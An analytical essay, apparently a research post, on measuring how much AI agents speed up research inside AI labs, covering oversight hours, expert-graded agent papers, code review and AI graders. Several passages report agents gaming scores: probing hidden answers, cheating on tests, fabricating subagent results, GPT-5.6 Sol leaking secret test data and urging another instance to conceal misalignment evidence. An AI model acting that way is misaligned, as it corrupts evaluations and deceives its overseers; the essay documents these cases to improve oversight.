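The table could instead understate the agents' improvement if the tasks within each time group became more ambitious. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human controls for length, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clearly anyone can specify them. OpenAI could separate the agents' improvement from changes in the tasks by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks, with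 the code and data as they were at the time.

### One intervention or more

The September report also counted interventions, the times when a person stepped in to correct or redirect an agent. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI grader to classify the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

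The unaided success rate therefore leaves out much of what people get from agents. If fewer than half of the successes are unaided, the total success rate is more than twice the unaided rate. Agents succeeded unaided on 13% of the longer tasks in March, so agents and people together would have succeeded on more than 26%. This assumes that both of OpenAI's reports count success the same way and that March was typical of the six months.

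A count of interventions doesn't measure how much help the agent needed. Typing "try the other dataset" and spending an afternoon rewriting the agent's plan each count as one intervention. The count also depends on how closely people watch the agent. A researcher who checks every half hour will correct small mistakes that a colleague who comes back the next morning either never notices or has to fix all at once.

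OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, although its agents failed at most of the longer tasks when left alone. Both can be true because OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't limit how much direction the system may need.

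### Where the ideas come from

Success rates measure performance on tasks that somebody has already chosen. To find out who chooses them, OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data) credited people with every idea they named as central, though models had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, the same day as the report, the same group said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour after pretraining, and in safety monitoring credited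 people with all the ideas they named for both models.

The second pretraining researcher's case shows how hard it is to divide credit. If the idea would have failed without the change, both contributions were necessary, and no percentage describes their shares. Asking only about central ideas also misses many small suggestions that nobody remembers a few months later. And people who take pride in their ideas may remember their own part of a conversation better than the agent's.

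Chan and colleagues propose surveying the people involved whenever a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as whether to start a large training run. Respondents would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes. Answering at the time would reduce memory errors, but researchers might still understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

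OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some described some of the agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. TechRadar adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. One pretraining researcher agreed that he was better at spotting which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

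### Output per oversight hour

Levels and success rates don't show how much time people spend on directing agents. For this we can divide the agents' output by all of that time:

output per oversight hour = good outputs ÷ hours spent (specifying + monitoring + steering + reviewing + repairing)

Suppose agents produce 20 outputs, 14 of them good. A researcher spends four hours writing the instructions, leaves the agents alone while they run, and then spends ten hours reviewing the outputs and discarding the bad ones. That makes 14 good outputs for 14 hours of the researcher's time, or 1.0 per hour.

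If she skips the review, the figure rises to 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5. But the six bad outputs are now in use, and someone will have to trace the faults and undo their effects. At two hours each, the repairs take 12 hours:

| | Full review | No review, repairs left out | No review, repairs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Reviewing | 10 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Repairing | 0 | not counted | 12 hours |
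| Total oversight | 14 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Good outputs | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Good outputs per hour | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The agents' work is identical in all three columns. The comparison assumes that the repairs only limit the damage. If they also turned the six bad outputs into good ones, the last figure would be 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25, and skipping the review would be the better choice. A laboratory that uses this measure has to say whether its repairs only limit the damage or also produce good outputs.

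In the version where repairs only limit the damage, reviewing an output saves human time if

chance that it is bad × hours to repair it > hours to review it

If 30% of the agents' outputs are bad and each bad one takes two hours to repair, an unreviewed output leads to an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 hours of repair. Reviewing it takes half an hour, so review is just worth it. If only one output in 20 were bad, the average would fall to 0.1 hours and the researcher would do better to stop reviewing. But if, at that lower error rate, each bad output took 40 hours to repair, the average would be 2 hours and she should review everything. So even very reliable agents may need a lot of oversight if their rare mistakes take a long time to repair.

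The rule also assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake. Suppose she catches only three of the six bad outputs. She still spends ten hours reviewing, and then has to spend six on repairs. The total comes to 20 hours, and the rate of 0.7 good outputs per hour is worse than without any review.

### Delayed repairs and easy tasks

People repair agents' mistakes after the other work is done, so a laboratory whose agents produce more each month will seem to get more good outputs per hour of human work than it does. Suppose that nobody reviews anything, every repair happens a month after the output, and the number of outputs doubles each month. In the second month, agents produce 40 outputs, of which 28 are good. People spend eight hours on instructions and 12 on repairs to the first month's work, so the laboratory gets 1.4 good outputs per human hour. It will get the same result every month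 while the doubling continues, even though each batch yields only 0.9 good outputs per hour once its repairs are included. The laboratory can avoid this error by counting repair hours in the month when the agent made the mistake, even if a different team fixes it.

A researcher can also get a high figure by delegating very little. If she gives agents only three easy tasks, which take an hour of her time in total, she gets 3.0 good outputs per hour. If she then adds the batch with 14 good outputs in 14 hours, her figure falls to 17 ÷ 15 = 1.1. Whether the larger batch was worthwhile depends on what else she could have done with those 14 hours, which the average doesn't measure.

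The measure also excludes compute, so a researcher can raise it by having several agents attempt each task and using an automatic test to pick the best result, however much compute that takes. Splitting one output into several also raises it, unless the laboratory weights outputs by something like the time a human would need to produce them.

Despite these problems, output per oversight hour is useful when human attention limits a laboratory's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June 2026. If 100 researchers can each spend four hours a day on oversight, and each hour yields one good output, the laboratory gets at most 400 good outputs a day however many agents it runs. To get more, it has to produce more per oversight hour, add oversight hours, or accept work nobody has checked.

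### Measuring the hours and the mistakes

The numbers in these examples are invented because companies do not publish enough data to calculate real ones. Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would supply most of the missing data.

The first is a record of how researchers spend their time. Software would use AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, separating ordinary research from prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. The software would misclassify or miss some oversight. Fixing an agent's mistake by hand would look like ordinary coding, and thinking about its results on the way home wouldn't be recorded. The software also can't record how tiring the work is, and employees may object to having their screens watched.

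To measure output quality, Chan and colleagues propose that the company examine a random sample of past AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, the company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, any defects found, how serious they were and when someone found them. These records would give the share of good outputs and show which batch each repair belongs to. The method works best for code, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a research paper has a defect and may discover one only long after publication.

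Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work could give the wrong impression of what review achieves. If people review the riskiest changes most carefully, the reviewed work may contain more defects even though review removed many of them. For low-stakes work, a laboratory could choose at random which outputs to review, then compare the hours later spent repairing reviewed and unreviewed outputs. This would show whether review saves more time than it takes.

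Review also serves oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They worry about the gap between how much oversight a laboratory needs and how much it achieves. Output per oversight hour has oversight time in its denominator, so a manager who tries to maximise it has a reason to reduce oversight. Researchers who do less of the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. The ten hours our researcher spent on review may have taught her something that improved her next instructions, but the ratio for a single batch doesn't include that benefit.

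Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to list which actions agents may take without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. They warn that exceptions may be easy to get and that approval can be perfunctory. A company could test for perfunctory approval by using its logs to measure how long people take to approve requests and how often they refuse. If people approve everything within seconds, the work that requires their approval is much closer to AL5 than to AL4.

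## How good is agent research when someone checks it?

We learn little about an agent's work when a person approves it within seconds. To judge how far to trust unexamined work, we need cases that someone checked closely. The best-documented cases range from two papers that experts rejected outright to a training method that scored four times as high as the best result two researchers got in a week.

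### Papers graded by experts

The rejections come from a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and the original authors graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

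One agent had to find out whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when new data made a model that predicts from tables of data less accurate. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for tokens, a separate budget for chips, and access to the web.

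The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. The agent that wrote the detector paper tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". He gave some credit to an alternative detector that beat two existing ones, but the agent compared them only on artificial changes to the data. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the alternative scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones.

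The agents handled the engineering well, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team reports spending over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining days. Both agents relied on small datasets that were mostly artificial or hand-picked, so even a good idea could easily have failed.

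A separate AI reviewer also warned the agents about many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. It read their drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their token budget unused. An AI reviewer like this might be an inexpensive way to check other agents' work. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers, so Kirgis and colleagues would need to test this one on a good paper to tell the difference.

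A log of either project would contain hundreds of experiments that ran correctly. An AI grader that scored them one at a time could report a high success rate for a project whose conclusions the experts threw out. **Agents can succeed at most of the tasks in a project and still fail at the project.**

This result should be treated cautiously. It rests on only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. The agents fell short of the standard of a top conference, but no person tried to answer either question in the same six days, so we don't know how a human would have done.

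The team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw most of the same failures, so the weak results probably don't come from one badly chosen set-up. That agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. Subagents misreported or made up results five times, but the agent coordinating the work caught it each time.

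### Methods scored by a test

Agents have done much better on problems that come with a score. In a project from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. Safety researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

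gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 agent-hours and roughly $18,000.

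The two budgets were similar. At $150 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, not counting their compute. But the people were adapting methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the final figure partly reflects luck.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared agents with a larger group of people. They chose ten ways a model can misbehave, such as lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the problem, measured by three to five public benchmarks. Each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a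 method that helped on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third scored zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

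Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had no chance to test an idea and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was.

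The agents were cheap, though. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in tokens, less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for eight hours. A laboratory that can score methods automatically can pick out the best ones, so the average attempt doesn't need to be good.

It is less clear whether agents need people to choose their research direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the scores were similar. Wen and colleagues found that their agents made much faster progress when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they crowded into a few approaches. Broad directions may help by getting agents to try a wider range of approaches, whereas a specific idea mostly gives them one more thing to try.

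### Did the gains hold outside the test?

A high score can come from a good method or from a weakness in the scoring. Wen and colleagues caught their agents exploiting several such weaknesses. Some agents changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted everything, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On maths problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right. On programming problems, they ran the code, so they no longer needed the weak teacher they were supposed to learn from. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

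The later study had stronger defences. Agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before each attempt. Another monitor reviewed the records afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8.

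The best check is to try a method somewhere the agents never worked. The top weak-to-strong method also did well on maths and programming, but another promising method worked on maths and failed on programming. The researchers then used Anthropic's production systems to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4. It had earlier recovered 78% of the gap, but this time it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they applied it badly, though they also say that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

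The results of the ten-problem study held up better. On every problem, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in almost all tests with Petri, a program that runs conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of benchmarks seems to have helped, since agents that optimised for only one didn't find a method that generalised.

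Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was not the independent check it had been for the small models.

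### Code that people merge and software that people use

Few laboratories publish checks on their agents' research, so the nearest thing to a large sample comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts into its codebase. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

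| | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output rose by a factor of 2.09, but not all of this was due to AI. He et al. compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. Some other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

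The quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, but the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but this doesn't show that the agents' code was as good as the old code, because people had read much less of it. Multiplying the figures in the table shows that the number of pull requests without any human review rose sixfold, from about 2.3 to 14 per developer per month. The number with a written comment hardly changed, going from 8 to 9. A bug that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert, and He and colleagues point out that their measures also miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

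Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for new features. The data can't show whether developers finally had time for old bugs or were fixing new ones that AI had introduced.

Open-source projects that build AI show a similar decline in review, though mostly among the heaviest AI users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 points lower. That gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. For "fleet operators", the study's term for a group of heavy AI users, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can't fully explain why it is low.

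AI-written code seems to take people longer to review. At He's company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size. They didn't need more rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds.

A merged change still has to become part of something that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. After adopting every type of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers increased their output by these factors:

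| Output | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that comes next. For a single stage in which both count equally, this gives

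output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code grows by a factor of 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output grows by 24%. If code grows without limit, output grows by only 26%. An even faster agent would barely raise output here until people get through the next stage faster or agents take it over.

Users ultimately decide whether software was worth making. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, where releases of new apps have generally increased since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and more of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study excludes software that companies build for their own use, which includes nearly everything an AI laboratory's agents write.

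### Does automatic scoring explain the difference?

These cases suggest that agents do best where a computer can score the result, partly because the laboratory can then sort through many attempts quickly. Suppose an agent proposes 150 methods, each with a 2% chance of being good. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. A perfect automatic test would let the laboratory find any good method with almost no human work, whereas without a test somebody would have to read all 150 proposals, which would take nearly four working weeks at an hour each.

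But the test has to be very accurate. On average, three of the 150 methods are good and 147 are bad. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, about seven bad methods pass along with the three good ones. **Even a test that rejects 95% of bad work can pass more bad work than good.** The more attempts agents make for each real success, the more the laboratory should discount a passing score. The discount was smaller in METR's NanoGPT experiment, where the maintainer would have rejected 40% to 50% of the agents' measured gain.

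Some evidence goes against the pattern. Agents have produced papers that passed peer review, where no computer scores the result. Kirgis and colleagues mention a paper by the system AI Scientist-v2 that scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and one by the system Zochi that a major language-research conference accepted. They give little weight to such cases because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a system that submitted ten would get at least one accepted 89% of the time. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS tested its own process with two committees, it found that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

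Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two or three days. A Claude model judged whether these sessions succeeded, so the usual caution about AI graders applies. The example was open-ended only in how to find the cause, because once Claude changed the setting, anyone could see whether the jobs still crashed.

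This may be a better distinction, since a task can be vague at the start and still have a result that is easy to check. The tasks behind the two rejected papers were vague and their results were hard to check, because even the AI reviewer's repeated objections didn't show the agents what a convincing answer would look like.

Anthropic also tested judgement more directly by asking Claude what to do next at 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher was about to go off track. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. If every moment fell into one of these two groups, researchers would have to be choosing badly at about 68% of moments for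 Claude to match them overall.

OpenAI's success rates don't fit the pattern neatly either. Its agents did far better at communication than at writing inference code, even though inference code is much easier to test automatically.

Besides scoring, the studies differ in the work they required. The agents in the ten-problem study made roughly 150 short attempts at each problem, while Kirgis's agents had to produce one long paper that would satisfy an expert. To test which difference matters, researchers could give two groups of agents the same question, and the detector question would suit this well. One group would get a score from a hidden collection of real datasets, and the other would get only the question. The same experts would grade both groups' papers without knowing which group wrote them. If the scored group did much better, laboratories could improve agents' research by building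 better tests. If both groups failed, the cause would be something other than the lack of a score.

Better tests wouldn't help with research whose errors nobody knows how to look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much AI safety research is of this kind, and that agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that both people and other agents miss. Nguyen could see what was wrong with the detector paper because he had spent months on the same question, but most of what agents produce in a laboratory will never be read by someone so well prepared.

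## How can agent work that nobody reviews be valued?

In a laboratory that runs thousands of agents, nobody reads most of what they produce. Researchers accept some results after a glance, build on some without checking them, and ignore others. The laboratory still has to decide how much the work is worth.

Reviewers' time will become scarcer if agents improve. Suppose reviewing a piece of work takes 5% as long as a person would need to produce it, so one full-time reviewer can keep up with the output of 20 people. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers itself on a path towards companies in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At 10,000, each employee would have the output of 100 people to review, and could get through only a fifth of it even by doing nothing else.

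Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. A laboratory that can't read all the logs can value the work at what it cost, look at whether anyone used it later, rely on an AI grader, or have people check a random sample.

### What Anthropic's monitors look for

In August 2026, monitors checked more than a billion of Anthropic's agent decisions and sent about 50 cases a week to people. These monitors screen only for unsafe conduct, which according to Mint includes both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. They would not flag an agent for running a pointless experiment on chips it is allowed to use.

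Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these counts as a measure of how well the company oversees its agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three variables behind it: coverage (the share of actions that monitors check), latency (how long a check takes) and the escalation rate (how often a case goes to further review). A laboratory could have excellent results on all three even if its research were worthless.

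Full coverage doesn't show how much misconduct the monitors miss. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, outsiders would need to find out how often the monitors detect known misbehaviour and whether independent testers can get past them.

Anthropic has good reason to monitor every action instead of a sample, because blocked decisions are so rare that a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including one. Bad research is far more common, so even a modest sample can be used to estimate how much of it there is.

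### Valuing work at its cost

National statisticians long valued the output of public services such as policing at what governments spent on wages, buildings and supplies, because these services have no market price. Britain used this convention until 1998.

The method cannot measure a gain in productivity. Productivity is output divided by input, and the method uses the same sum of money for both, so the ratio is always 1. If a school's teachers find a better way to teach reading and its budget stays the same, its measured output also stays the same.

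Applied to agents, the method values $1,000 of agent time at $1,000 whether the agent solved the problem or spent the day retrying a broken script. If a better agent later solves the same problem for $500, the recorded output falls by half. Statisticians can correct for a change in the price of computing, but they would still miss an agent that makes better use of the same computing. **A laboratory that values agent work at its cost can't use the result to find out whether agents speed up research.**

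The method assumes that the laboratory wouldn't spend more on the work than it was worth. If managers compare agents with other uses of the money, the cost is a lower bound on the total value, because the last dollar buys about a dollar's worth of research and earlier dollars buy more. But the researchers who start the agents don't pay for them, so the work may be worth less than it cost.

A laboratory can still reasonably use cost as a placeholder for the value of work it can't assess in any other way, provided it reports that work separately. If it has evidence about the results of $300,000 of agent spending and none about the other $700,000, it should report both numbers.

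### Valuing work by later use

A laboratory could value unreviewed work by what later happens to it. It could check whether code is still in the codebase after six months or another project has started to use it, whether another team has replicated an experiment's result, and whether a dataset has gone into a training run. This assumes that people who use a bad result will notice and stop using it.

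People can't notice faults in code that never runs or that nobody reads, so the steady share of reverts at He and colleagues' company was weak evidence of quality. A laboratory can improve the measure by counting only code that has run in later experiments, because that code has at least had a chance to fail.

Reuse is also weaker evidence of value when the users are agents. If ten agents build on the same flawed dataset, counting reuse makes it look ten times as valuable, even though the flaw has spread to ten projects.

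Replication has a similar weakness. An agent that reruns another agent's code will reproduce its bugs along with its results. It's better to give the second agent only a description of the experiment and have it write its own code. If each agent gets such experiments wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 9% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both will be wrong 30% of the time, and the replication adds nothing. Two copies of the same model may well be closer to the second case.

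Inclusion in a training run is stronger evidence, because somebody has committed a lot of compute to it. But a run usually combines many changes. Suppose agents propose 40 changes, the laboratory adopts them all, and the new model is better. Perhaps five of the changes helped and the rest did nothing. To find out which ones helped, the laboratory could do 80 small training runs and include each change in a randomly chosen half of them. It could then compare the 40 runs that included a given change with the 40 that didn't. This works if the changes don't interfere with each other much and if their effects carry over to larger models.

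As with delayed repairs, the delay in finding defects makes recent work look too good. Suppose two laboratories have equally careless agents, and people find 10% of the remaining defects in the agents' work each month. If the first laboratory's output has been steady for two years, people will have found about 62% of all its defects. If the second's output has doubled every month, they will have found only about 9%, because most of the work is new. The second laboratory will therefore appear to have far fewer defects for the amount of work it produces. The defect records that Chan and colleagues propose could be used to compare batches of the same age, though Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors.

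### AI graders

An AI grader can read all of the work and doesn't have to wait for anyone to use it. To take its verdicts at face value, we have to assume it rarely makes mistakes and, in particular, that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agents.

Suppose 30 of every 100 results are wrong, and the grader misses 10% of errors at random. It will pass three bad results on average. Now suppose half of the 30 errors come from a misconception that the grader shares with the agents. The grader will miss all 15 of those and an average of 1.5 of the others, so it will pass 16.5 bad results. A test that included only errors unrelated to the misconception would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

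A grader from another company may catch errors that a company's own model misses. A Claude model rates Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and the Korean summary lists verification of that model by a third party or by another company's model as a requirement. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so two of them agreeing is weaker evidence than two independent experts agreeing.

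Agents can also try to influence the model that checks them. METR (2026) reviewed incidents at OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A laboratory that uses one instance of a model to grade another therefore has to consider that the work may be an attempt to persuade the grader.

Some results are hard for any grader to judge. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them, and so leave out much of the messiness of real work. A laboratory can also leave it out by dropping the results its grader finds unclear, as OpenAI did with tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. Suppose the grader can't decide on 150 of 1,000 results and passes 510 of the other 850. The reported success rate is 60%. Even if every verdict the grader gave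 was correct, the rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 51% to 66%, depending on how many of the 150 unclear results were successes.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on what counts as a success. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, but detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

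By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

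| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks.

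A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two, and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those six tasks as on the other four, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution.

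Excluding the cheating runs also leaves very little data. According to The Decoder, METR designed only five of its 228 tasks to take people 16 hours or more. Without the cheating runs, METR had no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

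We learn little about a model's ability from a run in which it cheated, because it might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. But when measuring the value of the work, a laboratory should count the run as a failure, because it wanted a working program and got an exploit, which is worth nothing to it. It can only do so if it detects the cheating. METR searched for cheating, but a laboratory that accepts whatever passes the tests will count undetected cheating as success. The figure of over 270 hours came from counting cheating as success.

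### Correcting a grader with a human audit

A laboratory can measure how often its grader passes bad work by having people check some of the same results. Suppose an AI grader reads 1,000 results from a month of agent work and passes 700 of them. The laboratory then draws another 100 results at random from the same month. The grader passes 72 of these, but researchers who check them carefully pass only 48:

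| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| **Total** | **48** | **52** | **100** |

The grader made 28 false passes and 4 false fails, so its pass rate in the audit was 24 points too high. Subtracting this error from its pass rate on the 1,000 results gives

corrected pass rate = 70% − (72% − 48%) = 46%

The laboratory should count about 460 good results among the 1,000, and not 700.

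Correcting a grader's scores with audited results is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. The method combines a few reliable measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain, and it builds on older techniques from survey sampling. The correction works no matter how biased the grader is, but it requires that the audited results be a random sample of the same kind of work and that nobody used them to build or tune the grader.

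The same data show how uncertain the 46% is. We score each audited result as +1 for a false pass, −1 for a false fail and 0 if the grader and the people agree. The average score is 0.24 and the variance is 0.32 − 0.24² = 0.2624. The grader's verdicts on the 1,000 results have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Then

standard error = √(0.2624/100 + 0.21/1,000) ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 56%, which is wide but clearly excludes the grader's 70%.

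If the laboratory had ignored the grader and used only the people's verdicts, its estimate would have been 48% with a standard error of 5.0 points. So this grader made the estimate slightly less precise. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method, addresses this problem by giving the grader a weight λ that depends on how good it is. In our example,

corrected pass rate = 48% + λ × (70% − 72%)

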